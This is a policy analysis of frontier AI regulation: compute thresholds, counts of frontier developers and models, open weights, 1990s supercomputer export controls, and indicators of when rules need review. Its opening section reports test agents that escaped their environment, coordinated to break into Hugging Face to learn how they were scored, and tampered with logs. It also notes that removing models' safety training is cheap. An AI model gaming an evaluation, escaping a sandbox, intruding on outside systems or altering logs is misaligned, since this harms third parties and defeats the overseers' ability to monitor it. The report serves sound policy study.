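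In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems inside what it believed were isolated environments. Many of the agents worked together to cheat, and in doing so broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, working for METR. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 700 joined the attack, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

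GPT-5.6 went on public sale in the middle of that week, after a government review that looked at who would get access to it. OpenAI had full control over who used the agents in the test but not over what the agents did. A rule about access can guarantee only control over who uses them.

California's law does apply to incidents inside a company, as MultiState (2025) noted when the state adopted it. But this one probably fell outside the reporting duty because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there are no reports that the break-in injured anyone. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but nobody has reported deaths or damage on the scale that term requires.

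The remaining clause, on deceiving the developer, requires no injury. Tampering with logs looks like an example of such deception. But the clause excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it, and it applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion fits poorly, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and was not trying to provoke deception. A company's lawyers could much more easily argue that the deception did not show the required increase in risk. They could also question whether the models involved took more than 10^26 operations to train, since none of these clauses applies unless they did.

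California's new AI safety report, which Governor Newsom presented on 18 November, recommends extending disclosure to loss-of-control incidents such as this one (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026). This implies that the present law doesn't cover them, or at least that its coverage is too unclear. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If most of these cases hurt nobody, most would raise the same question about whether the law covers them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) had argued a week earlier that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

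Large developers send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are a poor substitute for incident reports because they describe a company's assessments and need not record what has gone wrong. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, as CalMatters explains, so other developers cannot learn from them. The state attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Courts can therefore examine what happens inside a company even if SB 53 did not require anyone to report it, but a lawsuit comes months after the event.

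### Whether to publish the weights of powerful models

The June recall gave supporters of open weights one of their best arguments. Hundreds of millions of people lost a product overnight because of a dispute they had no part in, including some who had built businesses on the product. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to Hashim's newsletter, even the National Security Agency reportedly lost access to Mythos, which its analysts had been testing. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can't be cut off in this way. It can also keep its data in-house and change the model to suit its work, and independent researchers can study a model's internals without asking its developer.

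The more general argument concerns marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, assessed marginal risk in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and that the government should watch for signs that this was changing. This was reasonable for the models of 2024, none of which could break into another company's systems over several days.

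Those who would restrict open weights argue that publication is irreversible and that users can remove the safeguards. Nobody seriously disputes either fact. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues showed that further training costing less than $200 could undo the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, which afterwards refused only about 1% of harmful requests. That model was too weak for this to matter much. But if a developer published the weights of a model with Mythos's hacking skills, and its safeguards were as easy to remove, anyone with a suitable server could use those skills. The developer could not withdraw the model, whatever was later discovered about it.

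Some developers have looked for ways to publish weights more safely. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker might achieve. The resulting model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, so the company released the gpt-oss weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of a model's training text, and the model then resisted attempts to teach it the subject over 10,000 further training steps. It could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering is also less promising for hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

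The marginal-risk test seems to merit more weight than either a general ban or a general permission, because its result depends on the model. Publishing a model no better than existing open-weight ones adds little danger, whoever publishes it, but publishing one well ahead of them in hacking or biology takes away months that defenders could have used to prepare. The House chairmen want more American open-weight models so that companies need not choose between Chinese models and American ones that are "expensive or restricted" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*). To win those customers back, an American model would have to match the best Chinese ones but not come close to Mythos.

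## How many developers are at the frontier, and how many models will the rules cover?

OpenAI and Anthropic are at the frontier by almost any test at the end of 2026. One or two others also qualify under stricter tests, and looser tests bring the total to nine, twelve or more. The number of models is larger and growing faster. Developers had released at least 33 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and forecasters expect the total to pass a hundred by the end of 2028.

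### Why a small number matters

A regulator can supervise five companies individually. METR's review of Anthropic took about two and a half people 11 weeks, or roughly 0.6 of one person's working year. Repeating it annually would take about three full-time people for five developers and seven for twelve. Reviewing a hundred models in the same depth would take about 60 people, all with skills that the developers also want.

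Voluntary agreements depend even more on there being few developers. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping a promise to hold back dangerous models, the chance that all of them keep it is 77% with five developers (0.95^5) and 54% with twelve. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record of pretraining loss. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on that measure, and not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan replied within weeks with Anthropic's own record, and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. Thirty companies seem unlikely to exchange data in this way.

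Information sharing also works better in a small group, since a company is more likely to describe a near miss to a few rivals than to a crowd. In Europe, companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, now have a task force led by the Commission's AI Office. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*, reported that it first met at the end of January, with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members. (A few competitors who meet regularly might also agree on things that competition authorities would dislike.)

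Finally, covering only a small number of developers keeps the total cost of compliance low. If a safety framework, reports and an audit cost each developer $5 million a year (an invented figure), five developers would pay $25 million in total, much less than the cost of a single training run at the American threshold. Two hundred companies would pay $1 billion, and many of them could not easily afford their share.

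### Counting the developers

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, that it estimates took more than 10^25 operations to train. It could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded that amount, and its entries stop around mid-2025. The 12 developers include Inflection, which lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, and Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. Epoch AI's capability data put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, so the model would cross the European Union's threshold of 10^25 if the true figure were just over 3% higher.

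At the 10^26 threshold, the same data contain estimates for only two developers, xAI (now called SpaceXAI) and Anthropic. The xAI models are Grok-3 and Grok 4. Anthropic's is Claude Opus 4, which has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 and a plausible range that extends well below the threshold. OpenAI and Google have probably trained models on this scale too, but they keep their figures secret.

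A capability test could count a developer as at the frontier if its best model scores at least as high as the best model available six months earlier. In June 2026 the top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 161.3, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and 161.0, for Claude Fable 5. The best score in December 2025 had been 154.7. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had models above that by June. Meta's Muse Spark fell short by less than 0.2 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. With a 12-month lag, the threshold drops to 147.1 and at least nine developers meet it, including four Chinese ones.

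Another index gives a different list. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported on 17 July that six laboratories had a model above 50 on its Intelligence Index, up from two in early June. Google was not among them, although a month earlier it had been in the top three by the six-month test. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh, behind Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu. A law that relied on a capability index would therefore have to name the index, and that choice could determine whether the law covered Google.

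California's revenue threshold of $500 million is easier to apply, at least to companies that publish accounts. Google, Meta and Alibaba exceed it because of their other businesses. Affiliates' revenue counts, so xAI exceeds it through SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic exceed it on their own sales. Z.ai reported revenue of 312 million yuan for 2024, about $43 million, so even a tenfold increase would have left it below the threshold. Moonshot AI probably fell short in 2025 as well. DeepSeek's status is less clear, because its founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose revenue might count.

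The list of companies that signed the European code is the least useful guide to who is at the frontier. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21, plus xAI for the safety chapter only. Only five of these 22 companies are among the 12 developers with models above 10^25. Many of the others are small companies with no model near the threshold. They could sign because most of the code covers lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models. Meta, Nvidia and every Chinese developer are absent from the list.

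| Test | Developers that pass | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated training compute above 10^25, to mid-2025 | Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | 12 |
| Estimated training compute above 10^26 | xAI, probably Anthropic; no reliable figures for Google or recent OpenAI models | 2 or more |
| Capability score within 6 months of the best, June 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
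| Capability score within 12 months of the best, June 2026 | The same three, plus Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, xAI, Z.ai | 9 or more |
| Intelligence Index above 50, July 2026 | Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | 6 |
| Within 12 months of the best, with revenue above $500 million | Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, perhaps DeepSeek | 6 or 7 |
| Signature of the EU code's safety chapter, September 2026 | Five from the top row, plus 17 others | 22 |

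Apart from the 10^26 test, for which too many figures are missing, only Anthropic and OpenAI pass every one.

### Two forecasts of the number of models

In April 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would exceed each legal threshold by the end of 2028. They used 2017 to 2023 releases in Epoch AI's dataset of notable models to see how developers had divided computing power between large and small models. They then projected the total compute that would go into training each year, assuming it would keep growing several-fold annually. They divided each year's total among models of different sizes, following the historical pattern and capping the largest model's share. This produced a simulated set of releases for each year, in which they could count the models above any threshold.

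A simplified example shows why the division matters so much. Suppose that all the year's training takes five times as much compute as the largest run. Let 80% of the total go to models between a tenth of the largest run's size and its full size, averaging three-tenths, and 18% to models ten times smaller. The number of models in each group is

5 × 0.80 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 13 large models

5 × 0.18 ÷ 0.03 = 30 smaller models.

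A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run covers 13 models that year. If the largest run then grows tenfold and the threshold stays fixed, the threshold becomes a hundredth of the largest run and covers 43 models a year, even if developers divide their compute the same way as before.

Kumar and Manning estimated, with 90% confidence, that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Each year would add more models than the last. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run to date would instead cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

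Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, uses similar data but starts from the largest training run instead of the total. In its median scenario, investment in that run's hardware grows about threefold a year, performance per dollar 1.3-fold, and the length of the run by 13% at first. Together, these increase the run's computing power about 4.4-fold a year, close to the historical rate of 4.6-fold. Epoch AI also projects how many notable models will appear and how many will be near the top, then distributes the rest across smaller sizes in the same pattern as from 2010 to 2024.

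The median forecast is that about 30 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment stops growing once the clusters under construction are complete, and the total reaches 61 by 2030. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion, more than 50 models a year use at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run, and the total reaches 528 by 2030.

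| Threshold | Models covered | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 103 to 306 in total by the end of 2028 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 | 45 to 148 in total by the end of 2028 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 | 80 in total by 2028, 235 by 2030 | Epoch AI |
| 10^27 | More than 100 in total by 2030 | Epoch AI |
| A tenth of the largest run | 14 to 16 new models a year, 2025 to 2028 | Kumar and Manning |
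| A tenth of the largest run | 11 new models in 2030 (3 to 56 across scenarios) | Epoch AI, as an assumption |

The two forecasts agree reasonably well. Interpolating between Epoch AI's medians for 2028 and 2030 gives about 137 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts rely on the same dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

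Both may also undercount, because the dataset includes only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many citations or users. In 2025 at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them counted as notable. Epoch AI's median projection is that 10^26 operations will be average for a notable model by 2030. Many other models above that line may attract no attention.

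### The trouble with a relative threshold

A relative threshold looks like the obvious choice on these numbers, because it continues to cover about 15 models a year, which a small office could manage. A fixed threshold eventually covers hundreds of models.

The case is weaker if developers differ greatly in efficiency. Grok-3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. If the largest training run had grown 4.6-fold a year since then, it would be about 7.5 × 10^27 in December 2026, and a threshold at a tenth of that would be 7.5 × 10^26. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26, so those would be exempt. Fable 5.0, one of the most capable models of the year, would also be exempt if Vladimir Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 is right. One company with many chips and mediocre methods could therefore raise the threshold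 enough to exempt its more efficient rivals.

The largest run may in fact have grown more slowly, but nobody outside the laboratories knows. This secrecy makes a threshold of a tenth of the largest run hard to apply, because a developer that doesn't know a rival's total can't check its own against the threshold before it starts training, as it can with a fixed threshold of 10^26.

### How the forecasts compare with the count so far

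The forecasts for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP look plausible. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list were released over a little more than two years, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 15 a year. To reach Kumar and Manning's lower forecast of 103 by the end of 2028, developers would have to release 20 a year from mid-2025. To reach the upper forecast of 306, they would have to release 78 a year, about five times the earlier rate.

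Fewer models seem to have passed 10^26 FLOP than Epoch AI forecast. Its median forecast was ten by the start of 2026, but its data contain estimates above that threshold only for Grok-3, Grok 4 and, with some doubt, Claude Opus 4. Missing figures account for part of the gap, since most of the leading models of the past year have no estimate. Even so, Epoch AI puts both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, OpenAI's largest releases of 2025, at around 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The forecast did not include the pause in scaling that Transformer described.

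Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the true number is lower still. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores, by comparing the model with others whose compute is known. In tests on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If a developer is unusually efficient, its models score better than their compute would predict, so the method overestimates their compute. This happens for every model from that developer, so the errors do not average out.

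The correction affects the American count more than the European one. Anthropic released at least five Claude models in the first half of 2026. A forecaster who placed all five above 10^26 might now have to remove three or four from that group, but all five could still be above 10^25. That difference is part of McCandlish's case for lowering the American threshold. According to IT之家, he said relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. He works for a competitor of OpenAI and cannot see its training data, but nobody has published a figure that contradicts him.

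### More models without more developers

The number of models can rise while the number of developers stays the same or falls. Between December 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI released at least nine models or versions that appear separately in Epoch AI's capability data, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep up with the cost of the largest training runs, yet the number of models above 10^26 FLOP reaches 61 by 2030.

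The number of OpenAI's nine releases that a rule covers depends on what the rule counts as a model. Epoch AI counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, so a single large run could lead to several reports. Forecasts that count runs can therefore understate the number of reports required under a law like California's.

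The number of developers can also grow without any new large training runs. Once a company publishes a model's weights, dozens of others can adapt the model and sell the result, as Anysphere reportedly did with Moonshot AI's model. These companies are developers in the ordinary sense, but most do not meet the legal definition because they use too little compute of their own.

A small regulatory office can cope much more easily with more models from the same five companies than with more companies. New models add transparency reports and notifications, many of them nearly identical, while new companies add safety frameworks, internal-risk summaries and people the regulator has to get to know.

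### Who the revenue test leaves out

The American states' revenue test exempts well-funded companies with little revenue so far from the heaviest duties. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion in its first funding round in 2025. That would pay for 18 training runs at the threshold of 10^26 operations, at roughly $110 million each. The company has so far shown no sign of training at that scale. Its November 2026 release, Inkling 2 Mini, is a small open-weight model that scores 20 on Artificial Analysis' index.

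Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Investors had given it about $3 billion by spring 2025. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations in California, it would have to report critical safety incidents but not write a safety framework. It would not have to publish a transparency report until it deployed a model.

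The test is also slow, because it uses sales from the previous calendar year. A company whose sales first pass $500 million in March 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028. Nine months is a long time in this industry, and a new company's revenue is likely to come from its first successful model.

Whether a state-backed developer counts as large depends on how the state funds it. Aramco earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year from oil, so it would qualify if it ever trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which built the Falcon models with government money, might have almost no revenue to count. Its budget would come from a treasury, and a court probably would not treat a government's taxes as an affiliate's income. The European Act has no revenue condition for its systemic-risk tier, so it would cover both developers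 once they put a sufficiently large model on the European market.

There are still good reasons for a revenue test. Accountants can check revenue, but nobody outside a company can yet check its training compute. Revenue is also a rough indication of how many people use a model, and a company with $500 million in sales can afford a compliance department. The test misses start-ups without revenue, but that gap is small at present because none is known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations. It would matter most if investors kept funding companies that plan to build very capable models and use them only internally.

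### Rising costs and cheaper followers

One view is that few companies will develop frontier models because doing so keeps getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of that year will require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment if current trends continue. Few companies can raise that much, and fewer would want to after falling behind. Epoch AI's tracker of who uses the world's AI chips, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, covers just five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI.

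The opposing view starts from the falling cost of matching existing models. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. The leading developers also don't own all the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, although Google and Meta used part of the rest.

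CNAS accepted both views, which are compatible. If the cost of the largest training run triples each year while the cost of a given capability falls by three-quarters, after two years the leaders will pay nine times as much as they do today, and a follower will be able to match today's models for a sixteenth of the price. Few companies will be able to afford to train the best models, but many will be able to afford to match those from two years earlier. A rule aimed at particular dangers will therefore have to cover many more developers than one aimed only at the best models.

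The summer of 2026 seemed to favour the second view even at the very top. Claude Fable 5's lead over its nearest rival shrank from four points on the Intelligence Index in June to one in July. The number of laboratories scoring above 50 also rose from two to six in six weeks, but this is weaker evidence because the number of developers above a fixed score tends to rise as everyone improves. But in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than its predecessor, and the two leaders were again Anthropic and OpenAI.

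Followers also depend on the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Chinese laboratories train on the leaders' answers, adopt methods that others have already proved and buy some of the same training material. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model in hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, lags by six to seven months, and ChinaTalk gives the same figure for Chinese AI in general. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months without an American leader to follow. All four Chinese developers would then fail the 12-month test, and the number at the frontier would fall from nine to the five whose chips Epoch AI tracks.

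## How can a regulator tell that an assumption has stopped holding?

A regulator can decide in advance which measurement would show that an assumption has failed, take that measurement regularly, and start a review when it reaches a set level. Planners have methods for doing this, and American supercomputer controls in the 1990s show how it can go wrong. The hardest part is getting measurements that don't depend on people with a stake in the result.

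### Planning for assumptions to fail

Assumption-based planning began at RAND, an American research organisation, as a way to check military plans. In James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, the planner starts with an existing plan and lists what must be true for it to work. The planner then picks out the assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan's success depends on them, and vulnerable, meaning plausible events could overturn them. For each, the planner chooses signposts, which are events or measurements that would show that the assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. The planner also identifies shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

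California's SB 53 assumes that compute tracks capability. This assumption is load-bearing because the law defines a frontier model by compute alone, and it is vulnerable because training methods keep improving. A top-ranked model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would be a signpost that the assumption is failing. Letting an official designate models below the threshold, as the European Act does, would be a hedge. A legislature can do less to shape this assumption than the one about visibility, because it has little influence over the discovery of better algorithms but could pay for tamper-resistant meters on chips.

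Dewar warns that organisations tend to forget the assumptions behind a successful plan, because these become part of standard procedures that nobody questions. He also admits that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented. In 1987, for example, his team noticed that a proposed American military doctrine assumed a lasting lead in long-range weapons. The lead did last, but by then the doctrine's drafters had added the need to maintain it.

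Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, pay more attention to timing. They worked on flood protection and water supply in the Dutch Rhine delta, where nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. In their method, each measure has an adaptation tipping point, at which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. Planners need to know only roughly when that will happen. They map the measures that could follow, like routes on a metro map, and set a trigger, the value of a signpost at which a change agreed beforehand begins.

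A trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because the next measure takes time to study, prepare and build. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate*, call this the lead time, and count back from the tipping point to find the last moment for a decision. The same reasoning works for a compute threshold. Suppose that efficiency improves g-fold a year and a new law takes L years to come into force. When it does, the old threshold will still cover a capability that takes C operations today only if

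C ≥ 10^26 × g^L.

With a lead time of one year and the sixfold yearly gain estimated earlier, the right-hand side is 6 × 10^26. Legislators should therefore start work as soon as a dangerous ability appears in a model trained with less than that, even if the model is still well above the threshold. If the model took 3 × 10^26, which is Vladimir Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5.0, they would have about seven months to do twelve months of work.

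The Dutch government's Delta Programme assigned a group of ten outside experts to watch for such signals. Their early warning that the sea might rise faster than the plan assumed led to more research but did not by itself change the plan. Haasnoot and colleagues judge a signpost by whether people can measure it, whether it gives enough notice, how often it raises false alarms or misses real changes, and whether it convinces the officials who have to act on it.

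### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States restricted exports of fast computers during the Cold War because they help with designing weapons and breaking codes. By the early 1990s it used a numerical threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which stood at 195 MTOPS in 1992 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). That threshold measured a machine's speed, while today's AI thresholds measure the total computation used to train a model, but both use computing power as a proxy for danger. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete, though it did not represent the main panel's views.

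In 1995 the Commerce Department funded a study at Stanford that applied much the same logic as Dewar's method. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, identified three premises behind the controls:

1. Some important national security problems require high-performance computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on such problems.
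3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

Without the first two premises the policy has no justification, and without the third nobody can carry it out.

Goodman and colleagues tested the premises by calculating two bounds. The lower bound was the speed below which control was hopeless, because the machines were too small, too numerous, too easy to upgrade or sold through too many dealers. In mid-1995 this was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS by their estimate. The upper bound was the lowest speed above that level at which sensitive uses began. One group of research and development uses started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. A workable threshold had to lie between the two bounds, so if there was no room between them, the premises had failed.

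In 1995, a control threshold could be set between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. But Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. By those figures, controls would stop protecting the least demanding uses in the first group within about two years, and those in the second by 2000. After that, a threshold could protect only uses that needed still faster machines. The study recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

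In January 1996 the government raised the limit for unlicensed computer sales to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia to 7,000 MTOPS, but set a limit of 2,000 for military buyers there. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, reviewed the decision in *Export Controls* (1998) and found that officials could not explain how they had chosen 2,000 when the study had classed anything below 4,000 as uncontrollable.

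GAO also criticised Goodman and colleagues for giving no empirical evidence that the slower machines were uncontrollable, and for using vague criteria. For example, they suggested that a machine might become hard to track once its maker had sold 200 units, or several thousand. GAO's own inquiries indicated that countries such as China could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. Both findings can be true, because GAO was asking whether China could buy elsewhere, while the Stanford researchers were also considering whether buyers could get American machines despite export controls. A regulator that monitors "availability" has to decide which of these it means.

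No one knew what the countries of concern could do with the machines, either. The 1995 study was supposed to find out but lacked the data. A 1998 follow-up, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, examined whether the three premises still held. It concluded that neither its researchers nor the government had enough information to assess which countries could use such computers productively.

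Raising the limit also left the government with less information about sales. It issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, and exporters had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military. After the change, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded by requiring advance notice of sales, as well as inspections after delivery, but by January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections.

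Meanwhile, engineers had learned to link many ordinary computers into a cluster. A committee advising the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. More than a year later, in August 2000, President Clinton set a new limit of 28,000, although a buyer could already get two and a half times that speed from parts that needed no licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective, and experts in government and industry told the auditors that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure, whatever the limit.

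The government made the opposite mistake in 2002, when President Bush raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS on the grounds that machines of that speed would soon be widely available. His report named ten companies as makers, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. The prediction had come from the industry, which had asked for the higher limit. Commerce officials said they had not done their own availability study because the industry had made its case informally. The 2002 increase was the seventh revision since 1993, and the limit had risen nearly a thousandfold in that time, doubling about every ten months.

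Ending the controls was harder than raising the limit. Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending them, but a law passed in the 1990s required them, and the House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, so some were faster than the machines that had needed a licence for China eight years earlier.

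The government replaced the measure in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS did not adequately distinguish cheap clusters from the specialised supercomputers that mattered most to national security. The new formula counts only high-precision operations. It multiplies a machine's speed by 0.9 if the machine has vector processors, as many specialised supercomputers did, and by 0.3 otherwise. The limit became 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion actual operations a second (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3).

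The rule also corrected a case of the forgetting that Dewar describes. Officials had repeatedly raised the main limit while overlooking an old MTOPS figure elsewhere in the regulations. They were still raising the replacement limit in 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

### Indicators for today's rules

A monitor for the four assumptions behind frontier AI rules needs at least five indicators, because scarcity and visibility can fail separately.

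| Assumption | Measurable claim | Indicator | Main data source | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tracks capability | At least eight of the ten most capable models took more than 10^26 operations | Number of the ten below 10^26 | Developers' own figures, with audits | 3 |
| Compute is scarce | Developers in countries under export controls are at least a year behind in compute | Largest cluster in those countries as a share of the world's largest | Satellite images, power data, customs records | One-sixth |
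| Compute is visible | Officials know roughly how much compute those developers rent abroad | Highest credible estimate divided by the lowest | Cloud companies' billing records | 2 |
| Developers control access | Open-weight models take long enough to match closed ones for defenders to prepare | Lag in months on a fixed set of hacking and biology tests | Independent evaluators | Less than 9 months |
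| Few developers matter | The regulator can review every frontier developer in depth each year | Staff needed for those reviews as a share of staff available | Capability scores, company accounts, staffing records | 80% |

These trigger levels are illustrative. The scarcity trigger assumes that efficiency improves sixfold a year, so a developer with one-sixth of the leader's compute is about a year behind. The access trigger assumes that defenders need six months to prepare and officials need three to complete a review. The trigger for the number of developers leaves enough staff to review a newcomer. If each review takes as much work as METR's did at Anthropic, nine developers would need 5.4 reviewers, or 90% of an office of six.

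Two of these indicators have already passed their triggers, according to the estimates given earlier. The highest estimate of China's rented compute is about 13 times the lowest, and the best open-weight model at hacking is six to seven months behind the leading model. Either figure would be a good reason to start a review, though neither shows on its own that a rule has failed.

Haasnoot and colleagues recommend using signposts for both outside conditions and how well a plan is working. Outside conditions usually give earlier notice. Results are often more convincing, although many other things also affect them. Most of the indicators above track outside conditions. An obvious signpost for results is a serious incident involving a model that no rule covered. One such incident should start a review even if all five indicators look normal.

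### Where the numbers could come from

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public estimates | A wide range of developers, including those no law covers | Analysts often infer compute from a model's capabilities |
| Legal notifications | Figures that a developer gives under a legal duty | Only developers above the reporting threshold send them |
| Company disclosures | Exact figures from the people who have them | The company chooses what to publish and when |
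| Compute logs | Nearly everything a company's chips do | The company labels the work and may use chips outside the log |
| Independent evaluators | Internal records alongside test results | Few people can do the work, and the company may redact their findings |
| Incident reports | Harm that the rules failed to prevent | They arrive late, and depend on how hard companies look |

A regulator that is notified only about models above a threshold can't learn from those notifications which models the threshold misses. California has this problem. The European Commission is better placed to monitor California's threshold than California is, because its own reporting threshold, 10^25 operations, is ten times lower. If the Claude models in question took more than that, Anthropic should have notified the Commission, and officials there may have known for months what the company told the public in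 December.

Compute logs could supply much of what a verifier needs to check the figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company keep a database of everything its chips do. Every entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. Entries for research would also identify the code, the datasets and any further jobs that the work started. Entries for running a model would also give the model and the number of tokens.

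The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, separate work that improves capabilities from other work, and estimate how much capacity was idle. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the totals. In one example, 64% of a company's compute goes to research on capabilities and 19% to serving customers.

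Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI development, but a regulator could also use the logs to add up one model's training compute. They don't consider the basic version robust enough if companies have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

If that means 6% of all the company's compute, the error is small for checking a slowdown but very large for checking a threshold. A company with a million H100-equivalents (an illustrative figure) running at half speed can perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations a year. Six per cent of that is about 9.5 × 10^26, enough for nine training runs at the American threshold, so an auditor checking a threshold would need to trace the jobs that went into each model as well as check the company's totals.

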